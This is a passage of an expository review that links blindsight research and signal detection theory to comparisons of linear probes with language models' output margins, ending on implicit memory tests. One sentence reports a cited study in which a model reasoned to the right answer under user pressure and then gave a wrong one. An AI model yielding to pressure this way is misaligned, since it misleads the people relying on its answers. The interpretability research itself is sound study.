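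The gap depends on the $\sqrt{2}$ rule, which doesn't always hold. Phillips cites a review by Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) that found little reason to accept it in general. Michel and Lau's reply to Phillips, *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, suggests that many of the failures come from calculating yes-no d′ badly. The formula assumes the two bell curves are equally wide, but in detection tasks they often aren't.

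Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, examined 11 visual detection datasets. Evidence varied about one and a half times as much when a target was present as when it was absent. The usual d′, which assumes equal variance, averaged 1.85, while a version that allows for the difference averaged about 1.4.

Suppose blank trials produce evidence with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and flashes produce an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With the cutoff at 2, the observer says yes to 16% of flashes and 2.3% of blanks, and the formula gives a d′ of 1. With the cutoff at −1, the observer says yes to 84% of both, and the formula gives 0. The observer's evidence is the same in both cases, with an AUC of 0.61.

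For GY, this error would make the finding look weaker, because a strict criterion inflates the usual yes-no d′ and so would have hidden part of his deficit in the yes-no test. Michel and Lau say that Azzopardi and Cowey also avoided the problem by measuring the whole curve of hits against false alarms. With that method, the $\sqrt{2}$ rule held in GY's sighted field and failed for static targets in his blind field. The failure is probably real and needs an explanation.

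### Phillips's case for weak conscious vision

Phillips argues that blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision, different in quality from normal sight, and that patients fail to acknowledge it because their criterion for reporting that they see something is strict. On this account, GY has one visual signal on his blind side, and it is conscious whenever he can use it to choose. The standard account requires a second, unconscious signal, so Phillips considers his own simpler.

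Azzopardi and Cowey themselves suggested in 2001 how one signal could produce the gap for static targets. The formula for d′ assumes that the criterion stays fixed from trial to trial. If it varies, the yes-no answers get noisier and the measured sensitivity falls. For example, if the true d′ is 2 and the criterion varies with a standard deviation of 1, the total spread rises from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$ and the measured yes-no d′ drops to about 1.41. Forced choice doesn't use the criterion, so accuracy there stays at 92%. A researcher who relied on the $\sqrt{2}$ rule would conclude that forced choice used extra evidence. GY's answers also depended on his earlier answers in a way that fits a varying criterion.

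Phillips also relies on evidence that GY's responses changed with the wording of the instructions. Stoerig and Barth (2001) flashed a bright white stimulus at many places in GY's blind field and told him to press a button when he saw something. He almost never pressed. When they told him to press when he was aware of something, he pressed for flashes across large parts of the field. Phillips argues that this change in wording should not have mattered if GY had no experience in his blind field.

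Persaud and Cowey (2008) report a result that is harder for Phillips to explain. They asked GY to say where a striped pattern had *not* appeared. When the pattern was high-contrast and in his blind field, he wrongly chose its actual location on 62% of trials, almost as often as when they asked him to choose that location (64%). They concluded that his information about the location was unconscious, because otherwise he would have used it to follow the instruction.

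Phillips replies that GY may have picked the side with the stronger signal as usual and switched only when he was sure he had seen something, which was rare. That is possible, but it's an odd strategy, because GY would have been right about 64% of the time if he had reversed every choice.

Many researchers regard matched performance as the best evidence for unconscious vision. They reason that if a patient does equally well on both sides but reports seeing on only one, performance cannot explain the difference. Phillips replies that very different experiences can produce identical scores. For example, a color-blind person can tell that a traffic light means stop from its position, and a person who cannot perceive shapes can tell from its color. GY might likewise get the same score on both sides from different experiences and be more reluctant to call one of them seeing.

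Something similar happens in people with normal vision. Lau and Passingham (2006) asked volunteers to say whether a shape was a square or a diamond when a second figure, the mask, followed it after 33 or 104 milliseconds. Accuracy was the same at both delays, but volunteers reported seeing the shape less often at the shorter one. Jannati and Di Lollo (2012) pointed out that the shape and the mask fuse into one object at 33 milliseconds but look like two at 104. People can work out the shape from the fused image but are less willing to say they saw it.

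### Michel and Lau's reply

Michel and Lau accept that GY is sometimes aware of something in his blind field, but they deny that this awareness explains his performance. A vague sense that something happened would not tell him whether the lines were horizontal or vertical, so he must be getting the orientation from elsewhere. They suggest he may have learned to notice side effects of visual processing, such as his own eye movements. That would explain why he reports awareness so much more often than seeing.

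They also accuse Phillips of leaving out part of a study he cites in his favor (Mazzi et al., 2016). The patient reported awareness more than half the time but performed at chance in four of the five tasks, so the patient's awareness had little to do with the features the tasks tested.

Their main evidence is an experiment by Persaud, Davidson, Cowey, Lau and colleagues, published as *Awareness-related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortices in blindsight* (2011). The experimenters showed GY faint stimuli on his sighted side and strong ones on his blind side, and adjusted the contrast until he could tell the stimuli apart equally well on both. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the sighted side and 3% on the blind side.

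If the evidence on both sides followed the same bell curve, GY's criterion would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations stricter on the blind side to account for the whole difference. That is a large shift, but Azzopardi and Cowey had already measured a difference of about 2 between his criteria in two tests. The percentages alone therefore don't rule out Phillips's explanation.

GY also bet money on his answers, and the bets are harder to explain. He was as willing to bet high on the blind side as on the sighted side, but his high bets on the blind side were less closely tied to being right. Suppose two people each get 75 answers out of 100 right and bet high on 60 of them. One wins 55 of those bets. The other wins 45, which is 75%, so that person does no better than betting at random. Both know they are doing well overall, but only the first can tell which answers are likely to be right.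 GY bet more like the second person on the blind side than he did on the sighted side.

Phillips had already objected to the betting results. A cautious person may bet low out of fear of losing, and the payoffs in this experiment made it safe to bet on every answer, so good betting did not require awareness. Michel and Lau reply that GY's equal willingness to bet rules out greater caution on the blind side. This seems right, but his equal willingness to bet doesn't rule out another of Phillips's suggestions, that the evidence fades or picks up noise between the answer and the bet, which could happen whether or not the evidence was conscious.

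Michel and Lau also ask why GY would use such different criteria in different places. They cite experiments by Gorea and Sagi (2000) in which people with normal vision had trouble keeping separate criteria for stimuli in different locations. But this finding can also support Phillips's view. In *Debate on Unconscious Perception* (2016), an earlier exchange with the philosopher Ned Block, Phillips suggested that patients may be unable to adjust a criterion that suited their vision before the injury, or one that suits their better side. A single criterion for both sides would be too strict for the side with weaker signals.

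### Ko and Lau's model

Ko and Lau (2012) turned a similar idea into a model of blindsight, in which the patient's brain fails to adjust its criterion to the weaker signals that follow the injury. We can see the effect with made-up numbers. Before the injury, an empty part of the visual field produces 10 units of activity on average and a flash produces 14, both with a standard deviation of 2. The criterion is at 12, halfway between, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. The injury then cuts all activity by a quarter. The averages become 7.5 and 10.5 and the standard deviation becomes 1.5, which leaves d′ at 2. If the criterion stays at 12, c is now 2, and the person says yes to 16% of flashes instead of 84%. (A real injury would lower d′ as well.)

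Phillips could accept this arithmetic, but he and Lau disagree about what kind of criterion it describes. In their reply to Phillips, Michel and Lau distinguish the criterion for responding from a perceptual criterion, which is the level of activity the visual system needs to produce any experience. For example, neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is around, but people don't see faint elephants as a result. If GY's signals fall below a perceptual criterion, he sees nothing, even though the signals can still guide a forced choice.

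Michel and Lau use the same distinction to explain why GY's criterion might drift. A person who sees some of the flashes can say yes when they see one. When experimenters push GY to say yes more often than he sees anything, he has to keep an arbitrary standard in mind, and it drifts. He is sometimes aware of moving stimuli on his blind side, which could be why his criterion is steadier for motion. Phillips attributes the drift to GY's having too little past experience with stimuli on that side. Michel and Lau answer that this explanation would require GY to have had more practice there with motion than with static objects, for which there is no evidence.

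Phillips doubts that a separate perceptual criterion exists and regards it as an extra assumption. Some independent evidence supports it, or at least supports the existence of biases that arise in perception. Jin and Glickfeld (2019) altered the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of mice, which shifted the animals' measured criterion with little effect on their sensitivity. The alterations came unpredictably from trial to trial, too fast for the mice to have changed their strategy.

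Researchers therefore cannot tell from a measured c where a bias comes from. Peters, Ro and Lau make a related point in *Who's afraid of response bias?* (2016), arguing that a fixation on removing criterion effects can mislead researchers. *Deflating inflation* (2019), by contrast, objects that Ko and Lau assume without argument that yes-no answers and confidence ratings measure what a patient experiences, an assumption Phillips rejects.

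### The debate since 2021

Nobody has settled the question since. *The nature of blindsight*, a 2022 review, still describes two opposing models: perception without consciousness and degraded vision.

Some of the strongest evidence against unconscious perception comes from people with normal vision. Peters and Lau (2015) asked volunteers to judge the tilt of a striped pattern in each of two intervals and to bet on the judgment they trusted more. One of the intervals sometimes contained no pattern. If people could judge the tilt without being conscious of the pattern, they should sometimes judge it well while betting at random, but as soon as the volunteers could judge the tilt, they also tended to bet on the interval with the pattern.

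Michel, in *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception*, argues that this proves less than it seems to. A volunteer who saw a grayish blob in one interval would bet on that interval, but might still be judging the tilt from an unconscious signal. Michel uses the term "criterion content fallacy" for treating evidence that people were conscious of something as evidence that they were conscious of the feature the task tested.

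In a January 2026 blog post, *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel questioned whether researchers should match performance at all. It would be silly to study the advantages of being tall by comparing people with equally long bones, because bones make up most of height. This is true even though height can change while bone length stays the same, as when people are a centimeter or two taller in the morning than at night. Similarly, if the ability to tell stimuli apart is part of consciousness, as one leading theory may imply, then matching that ability removes part of what the researchers want to study.

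In the comments, Lau replied that blindsight patients deny seeing anything while getting 80 to 90% of answers right, which is a much larger gap than a centimeter or two. Michel conceded that a dissociation alone does not prove that performance is a separate factor, but said that large dissociations are the best evidence anyone could have that it is. Schwitzgebel agreed with much of this but still thought the argument needed more work.

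### What carries over to language models

The separation of sensitivity from criterion is the part of this research that is useful for comparing a probe with a model, and it is easier to apply to a model than to GY. Azzopardi and Cowey had to infer GY's evidence from his responses, but a researcher with access to a model's output scores can read the margin on every question and calculate the margin's AUC directly. The AUC is safer than a d′ calculated from a single pair of hit and false alarm rates, which in the example with unequal curves was either 1 or 0 for the same evidence.

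A model can also have something like a wandering criterion. Suppose that with one wording of a question the margin is 6 for a valid conclusion and 4 for an invalid one, and with another wording the margins are 3 and 1. The valid conclusion scores higher within each wording, so the AUC is 1. If we pool the two wordings, the AUC falls to 0.75 because the valid conclusion with a margin of 3 scores below the invalid one with a margin of 4. A probe unaffected by the wording would then seem to separate valid from invalid conclusions better than the model does, when the only difference is that the model's margins shift with the wording. Comparing cases within each wording removes this advantage.

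Giving the model a literal forced choice is less reliable than asking about each conclusion separately and comparing the margins. Forced choice works for GY because people tend to pick the interval with the stronger signal. A model given two conclusions in one prompt might favor whichever comes first, and if it always did, it would score 50% regardless of what it had computed about them. Separate prompts avoid this problem, and comparing their margins gives the same pairwise score that AUC measures for the probe.

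Phillips and his critics agree that information about the flash affects GY's choices, but they disagree about whether he experiences the flash. Researchers don't need to settle the corresponding question about a language model to find out whether its cutoff is in the wrong place, because its margins and error rates are the same whatever they believe about its experience.

Like Radford's examinee, GY gives the right answer himself, so a model is most like him when its own output margins give a good ranking. A probe that succeeds where the margins fail is more like a brain scan that shows where the flash was while GY's guesses stay at chance.

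## Comparing a probe with the model's own answer probabilities

A researcher can find out where a model loses an answer by taking four measurements on the same questions. The first is the free answer, which is the text the model writes. The second is a forced choice, in which the researcher compares only the scores of the allowed answers, such as YES and NO, and takes the higher one. Unlike GY's forced choice, which compared two intervals, this kind still has a cutoff, at a margin of zero. The third and fourth are the AUC of the output margin and the AUC of a probe.

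If the forced choices are right and the free answers are wrong, the model has trouble giving its answer in the expected form. If the margin ranks the cases well but the forced choices are at chance, the cutoff is in the wrong place. If the probe ranks the cases well but the margin doesn't, the information is in the hidden states but doesn't reach the output scores.

A model can lose the right answer very late. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases in which Qwen3-32B reasoned its way to the right answer under pressure from a user and then gave a wrong one. In 84% of these cases, the model still gave the right letter the highest probability just before it answered, so the right answer could be found without a probe.

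A probe also starts with an advantage over the margin, because the margin is itself a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state:

$$m = (u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}}) \cdot h$$

Here $u_{\text{YES}}$ and $u_{\text{NO}}$ are the rows of the output matrix for the two tokens. A linear probe on the same hidden state could reproduce the margin by using the same weights. With enough labeled examples, it should do at least as well as the margin, and probably slightly better, because its weights are trained for this one task.

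### The logic test, step by step

Villuri and colleagues built the logic test from an existing collection of 600 sets of premises, covering 30 logical structures on 20 topics each. Each set appeared twice, once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed by a single edit, usually a negation. They tested Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It answered YES to all 1,200 items, and reversing the order of the options did not change any of these answers.

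The probe had an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the output margin. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and at that distance a bell curve puts about two cases in a million on the NO side. (The response criterion c uses the spread within each kind of case. In those units the model's cutoff was about 6 from the midpoint, compared with about 2 for GY.)

The researchers then fitted one new cutoff. They chose it on 29 structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this until every structure had been tested. The cutoff was near 2.93, so the output counted as YES only when YES was about 19 times as probable as NO. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the cutoff at the median margin worked equally well, and that doesn't require knowing any of the right answers, only that half of the conclusions are valid.

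We can check whether 81% is plausible. The formula that links forced-choice accuracy to d′ also works backward from the AUC:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(0.887) \approx 1.41 \times 1.21 \approx 1.71$$

When half the cases are valid, the best cutoff is midway between the two curves, and the accuracy there is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right) = \Phi(0.86) \approx 0.80$$

The same calculation for the probe's AUC gives a d′ of about 2.54 and an accuracy of about 90%, close to the 89.8% the probe actually achieved. The new cutoff recovered 31 of the 40 points of accuracy separating the model's answers from the probe. The other 9 require information that the margin doesn't contain.

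Giving the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect as moving the cutoff. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%. The AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples seem to have corrected the model's bias without teaching it much logic. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90%. No cutoff on the original margins could have reached that accuracy, so the reasoning must have done more than correct the bias.

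The right cutoff depends on the wording. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer labels and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 versions with meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93) and was at chance beyond about two standard deviations. The AUC of the margins varied much less. A cutoff fitted on one phrasing also worked less well on another, especially when the two phrasings had very different average margins.

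The bias was already present, at 2.6 standard deviations, before the developers trained the model to follow instructions, so it doesn't seem to result from training the model to please users.

The probe's AUC of 0.964 overstates how much logical reasoning the model did. A probe still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises, probably because many of the invalid conclusions sound implausible on their own. The best evidence that the model combined the premises with the conclusion comes from invalid conclusions that reused the words of the valid ones but swapped their roles. On those, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

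Larger models did not have the cutoff problem:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced choice, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Output margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin with fitted cutoff, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's free answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Its margin was almost as good as the probe, so someone who compared the probe (0.989) only with the free answers (84.8%) might have overestimated how much information the model had but didn't express. The small remaining difference between the margin and the probe was probably real, since a probe was right about 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model misjudged.

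### Three diagnoses

For cases where the answers carry no information, as when a model always says YES, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. (They call the second one "misalignment" as well as concealment, because the weights that produce the margin point in the wrong direction.)

| Diagnosis | Output margin | Probe | What should repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A new cutoff, or a prompt that shifts the margins |
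| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Only methods with access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing |

In a second test of the scheme, an ant moves around a grid and the model judges whether a proposed final position is right. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone didn't reveal whether it was right. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which is close to the 0.5 expected by chance. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704. The probe's low score on the longer paths is reassuring because it shows that this kind of probe doesn't find an answer everywhere researchers look for one.

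*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) reports a clearer case of concealment in models that take images as well as text. When the models had to match exact copies of squiggles across images, probes beat the models' answers by 15 to 25 percentage points in all but one model, even after the researchers recalibrated the output. On another task, both the probe and the output were near chance.

Information can also be lost at two steps. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026), a model with 9 billion parameters chose among three answers. Scoring each answer by the probability of its full text was no more accurate than chance. Using the scores for single-token labels raised accuracy to 24 percentage points above chance, and a probe reached 49 points above. About half of the loss therefore happened before the model produced its output scores, and half when the scores for several tokens were combined into one.

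Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, favor concealment as the general explanation. They found one set of directions in the hidden states that carries the right answer and another that determines the model's choice, and they reduced the gap by aligning the two while the model ran. But repairing the model internally doesn't rule out miscalibration. Shifting the last hidden state by a fixed amount along the weights that produce the margin changes every margin by the same constant, which is equivalent to moving the cutoff. An internal repair therefore supports concealment only if moving the cutoff has already failed to close the gap.

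The diagnoses have other limits. Many cases fall between them. For example, the 0.6B model on the logic test was mostly miscalibrated, with a little concealment. "Concealed" suggests a motive, but the measurement only shows that a probe can find something the output scores don't reflect. "Absent" means that linear probes found nothing, though a more complicated classifier might have found something.

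The predictions about repair only cover what the model has computed by the time it answers. A model that cannot track the ant without writing anything down might succeed if it wrote down each position, so the prediction of "nothing" for the third diagnosis is too pessimistic.

One failure doesn't fit the table. Villuri and colleagues had models answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With the options in one order, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning it ranked 97% of the pairs the wrong way round. Changing the cutoff can't fix this ranking, but swapping the two labels would.

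### When the model writes its own conclusions

The comparisons so far depend on a small set of allowed answers. When models wrote their own conclusions, there was no single margin to compare with the probe, so Villuri and colleagues compared the probe with a classifier that used the ten visible features of the text. With labels from keyword matching, the classifier had an AUC of 0.870 on unfamiliar structures, and the probe had 0.856. When two stronger language models judged the conclusions, the classifier outperformed the probe by 12 to 13 points for the 4B model.

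The labels were part of the problem. Keyword matching counted 15.7% of the conclusions as correct, compared with 5.5% under the strict judgments. Whether a conclusion contains the expected keywords depends partly on its length and format, so a probe can predict the keyword label from these. Such a probe can also do well on new topics and structures, because long answers contain more keywords there too.

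Probes that predict the outcome before the model starts writing have a similar weakness. On unfamiliar structures, four measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predict the outcome better than every probe. The hidden states may still contain information that these measures don't capture.

### Ranking the answers to a single question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, make the best case for a larger gap. They define how well a model knows the answer to a question by taking every pair of one correct and one plausible incorrect answer and counting how often the correct one gets the higher score:

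$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}$$

$K$ is like an AUC within one question. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves $K$ unchanged, so a misplaced cutoff cannot explain a gap in $K$ between the probe and the model's own answer probabilities.

The score can come from the model's output or from a probe, and the model has hidden knowledge if the probe outperforms every output-based score. Gekhman and colleagues tried three output-based scores: the probability that the model would write the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability of the word "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

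One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Two answers were correct, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four were incorrect, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put the correct one higher in three pairs, with "BMW" first overall and "Volvo Buses" last. Asking the model whether each answer was true got five pairs right, and the probe got all eight.

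The full study covered about 1,700 questions on obscure facts, such as who wrote a book or which label released a record. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the right answer if it was missing. The probe's training questions shared no people or things with the test questions. The probe had the highest $K$ for all three models on all four types of question, with an average relative lead of 40% over the best output score. For example, if the output ranked 60% of the pairs correctly, a 40% lead would put the probe at 84%.

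The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small because asking the model whether an answer was true worked well. With only the other two output scores, Llama's gap would have been much larger. The researchers could not test every possible output score, so a better question might shrink the gaps for Gemma and Mistral too.

On 9% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was correct, yet the probe scored the correct answer above all the wrong ones. This is hard to explain if the probe had only learned which answers the model tends to give. The correct answers in the probe's training set were the model's top choices, so such a probe should have given a low score to an answer that was never sampled.

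The practical benefit was small. Always taking the most likely token answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Choosing among 1,000 samples by probability gave 22.3%, and choosing with the probe gave 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to sets of samples that lacked it, the probe reached 32.0%, so most of the potential gain came from answers that the models did not produce.

### Evidence that the output is usually better

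In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. Using 50 labeled questions, they averaged the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers separately, then used the difference between the two averages as a direction for scoring new answers.

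Across 12 models and three benchmarks, the direction did worse than the best output score in all 36 comparisons, by between 3.4 and 26.0 points. The best output scores came from showing the model lettered options and reading the probabilities of the letters. An older method, cloze scoring, uses the probability of each option's text. The direction beat cloze scoring in 34 of the 36 comparisons, so if cloze scoring had been the only baseline, the experiment would have looked like strong evidence of hidden knowledge.

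With 200 questions instead of fifty, the direction was still 8.2 to 12.8 points behind the output, although the argument about copying the margin implies that a better-trained probe should catch up. A full probe trained by logistic regression did no better than the direction. A researcher with a few hundred labels would therefore have done better to read the letter probabilities, even though the hidden states must contain at least as much information as the output, since the model computes the output from them.

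TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, was the exception. The direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by as much as 41.3 points. The TruthfulQA direction was nearly unrelated to the directions from the other benchmarks, and it worked almost as well when Armstrong and colleagues derived it from the answers alone. The models' hidden states seem to separate true-sounding statements from false ones even when the models choose the misconception. The direction had no advantage for Qwen2.5-14B, which suggests that the outputs of larger models become as accurate as the direction.

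*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares a probe with another output measure, the uncertainty of the model's output. The probe predicted which groups of physics questions would expose a model's reliance on misleading shortcuts. It beat a classifier based on word counts by 0.11 in AUC, but it beat output uncertainty by only 0.033, with a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.141. With 135 groups of questions, the study could not show a difference in performance between the two.

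### Two large gaps without a margin

Some of the largest gaps come from studies that do not report how well the output margin ranks the cases. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, tested whether Llama models could find passages in Augustine's Latin sermons that echo each other in form. They used a ranking measure that equals 1 when all the true matches come first. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.93, while the same model's own ratings of each candidate, from 0 to 10, scored 0.18.

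However, parallel passages tend to be close together. Ranking the candidates by their distance from the given passage in the sermon, without any language model, scored 0.98. The probe used hidden states from the whole sermon, which can reflect where a passage is. The researchers shuffled the candidates in the prompts to remove this clue. The probe and the prompts were therefore tested on different tasks, and the probe might have succeeded without detecting any rhetoric. On a second task, matching stories with the same moral, distance could not help, and both the probe and the prompts scored about 0.35.

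McGovern and colleagues also point out that two much stronger models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 0.9 on the sermons from prompts alone. This shows that the task is possible without the distance clue, but not that the small model had done it internally.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a gap of about 50 points between probe accuracy and answer accuracy in nine models. The models were given short stories whose evidence contradicts common sense (a story might say that wet streets cause rain) and then answered yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The probes were at least about 97% accurate, while most of the models answered with about 50% accuracy.

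The paper doesn't give an AUC for the output margin, but its figures allow a rough check. Of the 80 questions, 38 had the answer yes. The 1.5B model said yes to all 80, just like the model in the logic test, so its margins could have ranked the questions perfectly or not at all. The 7B model is more informative. It said yes to 56 questions and got 40 right, which works out to 27 of the 38 true cases and 29 of the 42 false ones:

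$$d' = z(0.71) - z(0.69) \approx 0.06$$

If the two bell curves are equally wide, the margin's AUC is only about 0.52, and no new cutoff would help much. The cutoff alone therefore probably doesn't explain the 7B model's gap, unless the model's margins rank well within each question format but shift from one format to another.

A bigger problem is that the probe may have picked up the format of the question, which would let it score well without detecting what the story implied. It learned to tell forward causal links from reversed ones, and *Causal Tongue-Tie* acknowledges that this label is partly confounded with format. A 14B model's answers and its probe were both right on all 144 controlled questions that the researchers built to separate causal links from mere association, so the gap between them disappeared.

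The same models did very well when they had to choose between two causal directions labeled A and B, but the correct option was always A, so their success may not mean that yes-or-no questions are the obstacle. The 7B model did not simply prefer A, since it chose A less than 40% of the time when the options were "yes" and "no" sentences. Swapping the order of the two directions would show whether the models were choosing the correct direction or just option A.

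In several follow-up tests the right answer was always yes, so a model that cannot tell the cases apart would get a perfect score if the cutoff were low enough. These tests therefore cannot separate sensitivity from criterion. The per-question probabilities are public, so anyone could calculate the missing AUC from the original 80 questions.

### Why the studies disagree

Gekhman and colleagues scored each answer separately, while Armstrong and colleagues' best baseline gave the model all the options together. Comparing options may help a model as much as comparing intervals helped GY, so some of the 40% gap might disappear if the model chose among lettered options. But a multiple-choice test supplies the right answer, so it can't show that a model would never have produced that answer itself.

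A probe also gets labeled examples that the model doesn't. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, replicated the usual finding that probes beat outputs, using two older models and three sets of questions. They then trained one of the models on labeled questions and answers. After that, its outputs beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two of the sets and trailed it by 1.7 on the third. On two of the three sets, the probe was rarely confidently right when the output was confidently wrong. More often, one of the two had low confidence.

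The kind of question also matters. In the logic test, everything the model needs is in the prompt, whereas an obscure fact has to come from what the model learned in training. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes on a different model's hidden states did about as well as probes on the model's own, because the models mostly found the same questions hard. When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. This fits the larger gap that Gekhman and colleagues found for facts.

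Model size alone does not explain the disagreement. In the logic test, the probe's lead over the margin fell from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models grew, and the TruthfulQA advantage disappeared in one of the larger models. But Gekhman and colleagues found a 12.5% gap in a model with 32 billion parameters, close to the 14% they found in one with 8 billion. In *Seen but Unsaid*, the gap grew between 2 and 4 billion parameters and shrank between 8 and 32 billion. The largest model in any of these probe comparisons, with 72 billion parameters, was tested in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, where the probe's label is in doubt.

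## Implicit memory and the need for matched tests

Studies of probes often get conflicting results because they give the probe and the model different tests. Memory researchers had the same problem when some patients with amnesia seemed to remember a list of words on one test but not on another.

### Word completion in amnesia

In a series of experiments that began in 1968, Warrington and Weiskrantz showed amnesic patients lists of common words. The patients later recalled few of the words and had great trouble telling them from new ones. But when they saw fragments of the words, or only the first letters, they produced the words about as often as people without amnesia. According to Schacter, patients often didn't remember having seen any list and treated the fragments as a "guessing game".

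Other researchers sometimes found that patients did worse than healthy people on this kind of test. Graf, Squire and Mandler, in *The information that amnesic patients do not forget* (1984), showed that the result depends on the instructions. Participants studied words such as "motel" and later saw three-letter stems such as MOT, each of which could begin at least ten words. When the experimenters asked for the first word that came to mind, patients and controls gave the studied word equally often, roughly half the time, compared with about one time in ten for words they had not studied. Psychologists call this effect of earlier exposure "priming". When the experimenters asked participants to use the same stems to remember words from the list, the controls did better than the patients.

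The list, the stems and the required response were the same in both tests, so none of them can explain why the patients were normal on one and impaired on the other. Comparing stem completion with unaided recall of the list would have been less informative, because a stem helps anyone. Amnesic patients don't fail every explicit test. The patients in Shimamura and Squire's *Long-Term Memory in Amnesia* (1988) could remember some of the material when they got a cue or a recognition test. Shimamura and Squire tested them an hour after learning and the controls after one to two weeks, because healthy people tested after an hour would have remembered far more.

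An old explanation for such results is that the memory is weak. Korsakoff suggested in 1889 that his amnesic patients kept traces too faint to reach consciousness but strong enough to influence their thinking. This resembles the strict-criterion account of blindsight, with one signal and two thresholds. Schacter rejects it because experimenters can change performance on one test while leaving the other alone. Jacoby and Dallas (1981) had people answer questions either about a word's meaning or about its letters. Thinking about meaning made people better at recognizing the word later, but no better at identifying it when it flashed briefly on a screen. Hearing the word instead of reading it had the opposite pattern of effects: it greatly reduced the later benefit for identification and hardly affected recognition. If both tests measured the strength of one trace, whatever strengthened it should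 have helped on both. (Whether such results also show that there are two memory systems is a separate matter, which Schacter left open.)

### Process dissociation

A healthy participant completing stems may notice that the words come from the list and start trying to remember them, and then the "implicit" test partly measures explicit memory. Moscovitch, a neuropsychologist, cites Jacoby for the view that no memory test is likely to be "process-pure".

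In *A process dissociation framework* (1991), Jacoby proposed separating the two influences by setting them against each other. In the inclusion condition, participants complete each stem with a studied word, or with the first word that comes to mind if they can't remember one. In the exclusion condition, they must complete it with a word that was *not* on the list. Suppose they consciously recollect the studied word with probability $R$, and it comes to mind automatically with probability $A$. Then the chance of writing the studied word is

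$$I = R + (1-R)A \qquad\qquad E = (1-R)A$$

for inclusion and exclusion. In the exclusion condition, a studied word only slips through when it comes to mind without recollection. Solving for the two unknowns gives

$$R = I - E \qquad\qquad A = \frac{E}{1-R}$$

Jacoby, Toth and Yonelinas applied this in 1993. People who had studied the words with full attention wrote the studied word for 61% of stems in the inclusion condition and 36% in the exclusion condition. That makes $R$ 0.25 and $A$ 0.36/0.75, or 0.48. People who had a second task to do while studying wrote it for 46% of stems in both conditions, so their $R$ was 0 and their $A$ was 0.46. Distraction had removed the recollection and left the automatic influence almost untouched. (Some of $A$ is luck, because the studied word would sometimes come to mind without any study. Researchers estimate this from words that weren't on the list.)

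The equations assume that recollection and automatic influence are independent, and critics soon pointed out that they may not be. Suppose half the words are easy, with $R = 0.5$ and $A = 0.8$, and half are hard, with $R = 0$ and $A = 0.2$. On average, participants write the studied word 55% of the time in the inclusion condition and 30% in the exclusion condition. The formulas give the correct average for $R$, 0.25, but they give 0.4 for $A$ when the true average is 0.5.

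Persaud and Cowey used an exclusion test when they instructed GY to choose where the pattern had *not* appeared. A researcher could try the same with a language model by asking for right answers in one run and deliberately wrong ones in another. But a model that answers YES to everything, like the one in the logic test, would be right half the time under both instructions. The formulas would then give $R = 0$ and $A = 0.5$, which would look like strong automatic influence but would only reflect response bias. The method works only if the subject understands the exclusion instruction and tries to follow it, and researchers would have to check this separately for a model.

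### The information and sensitivity criteria

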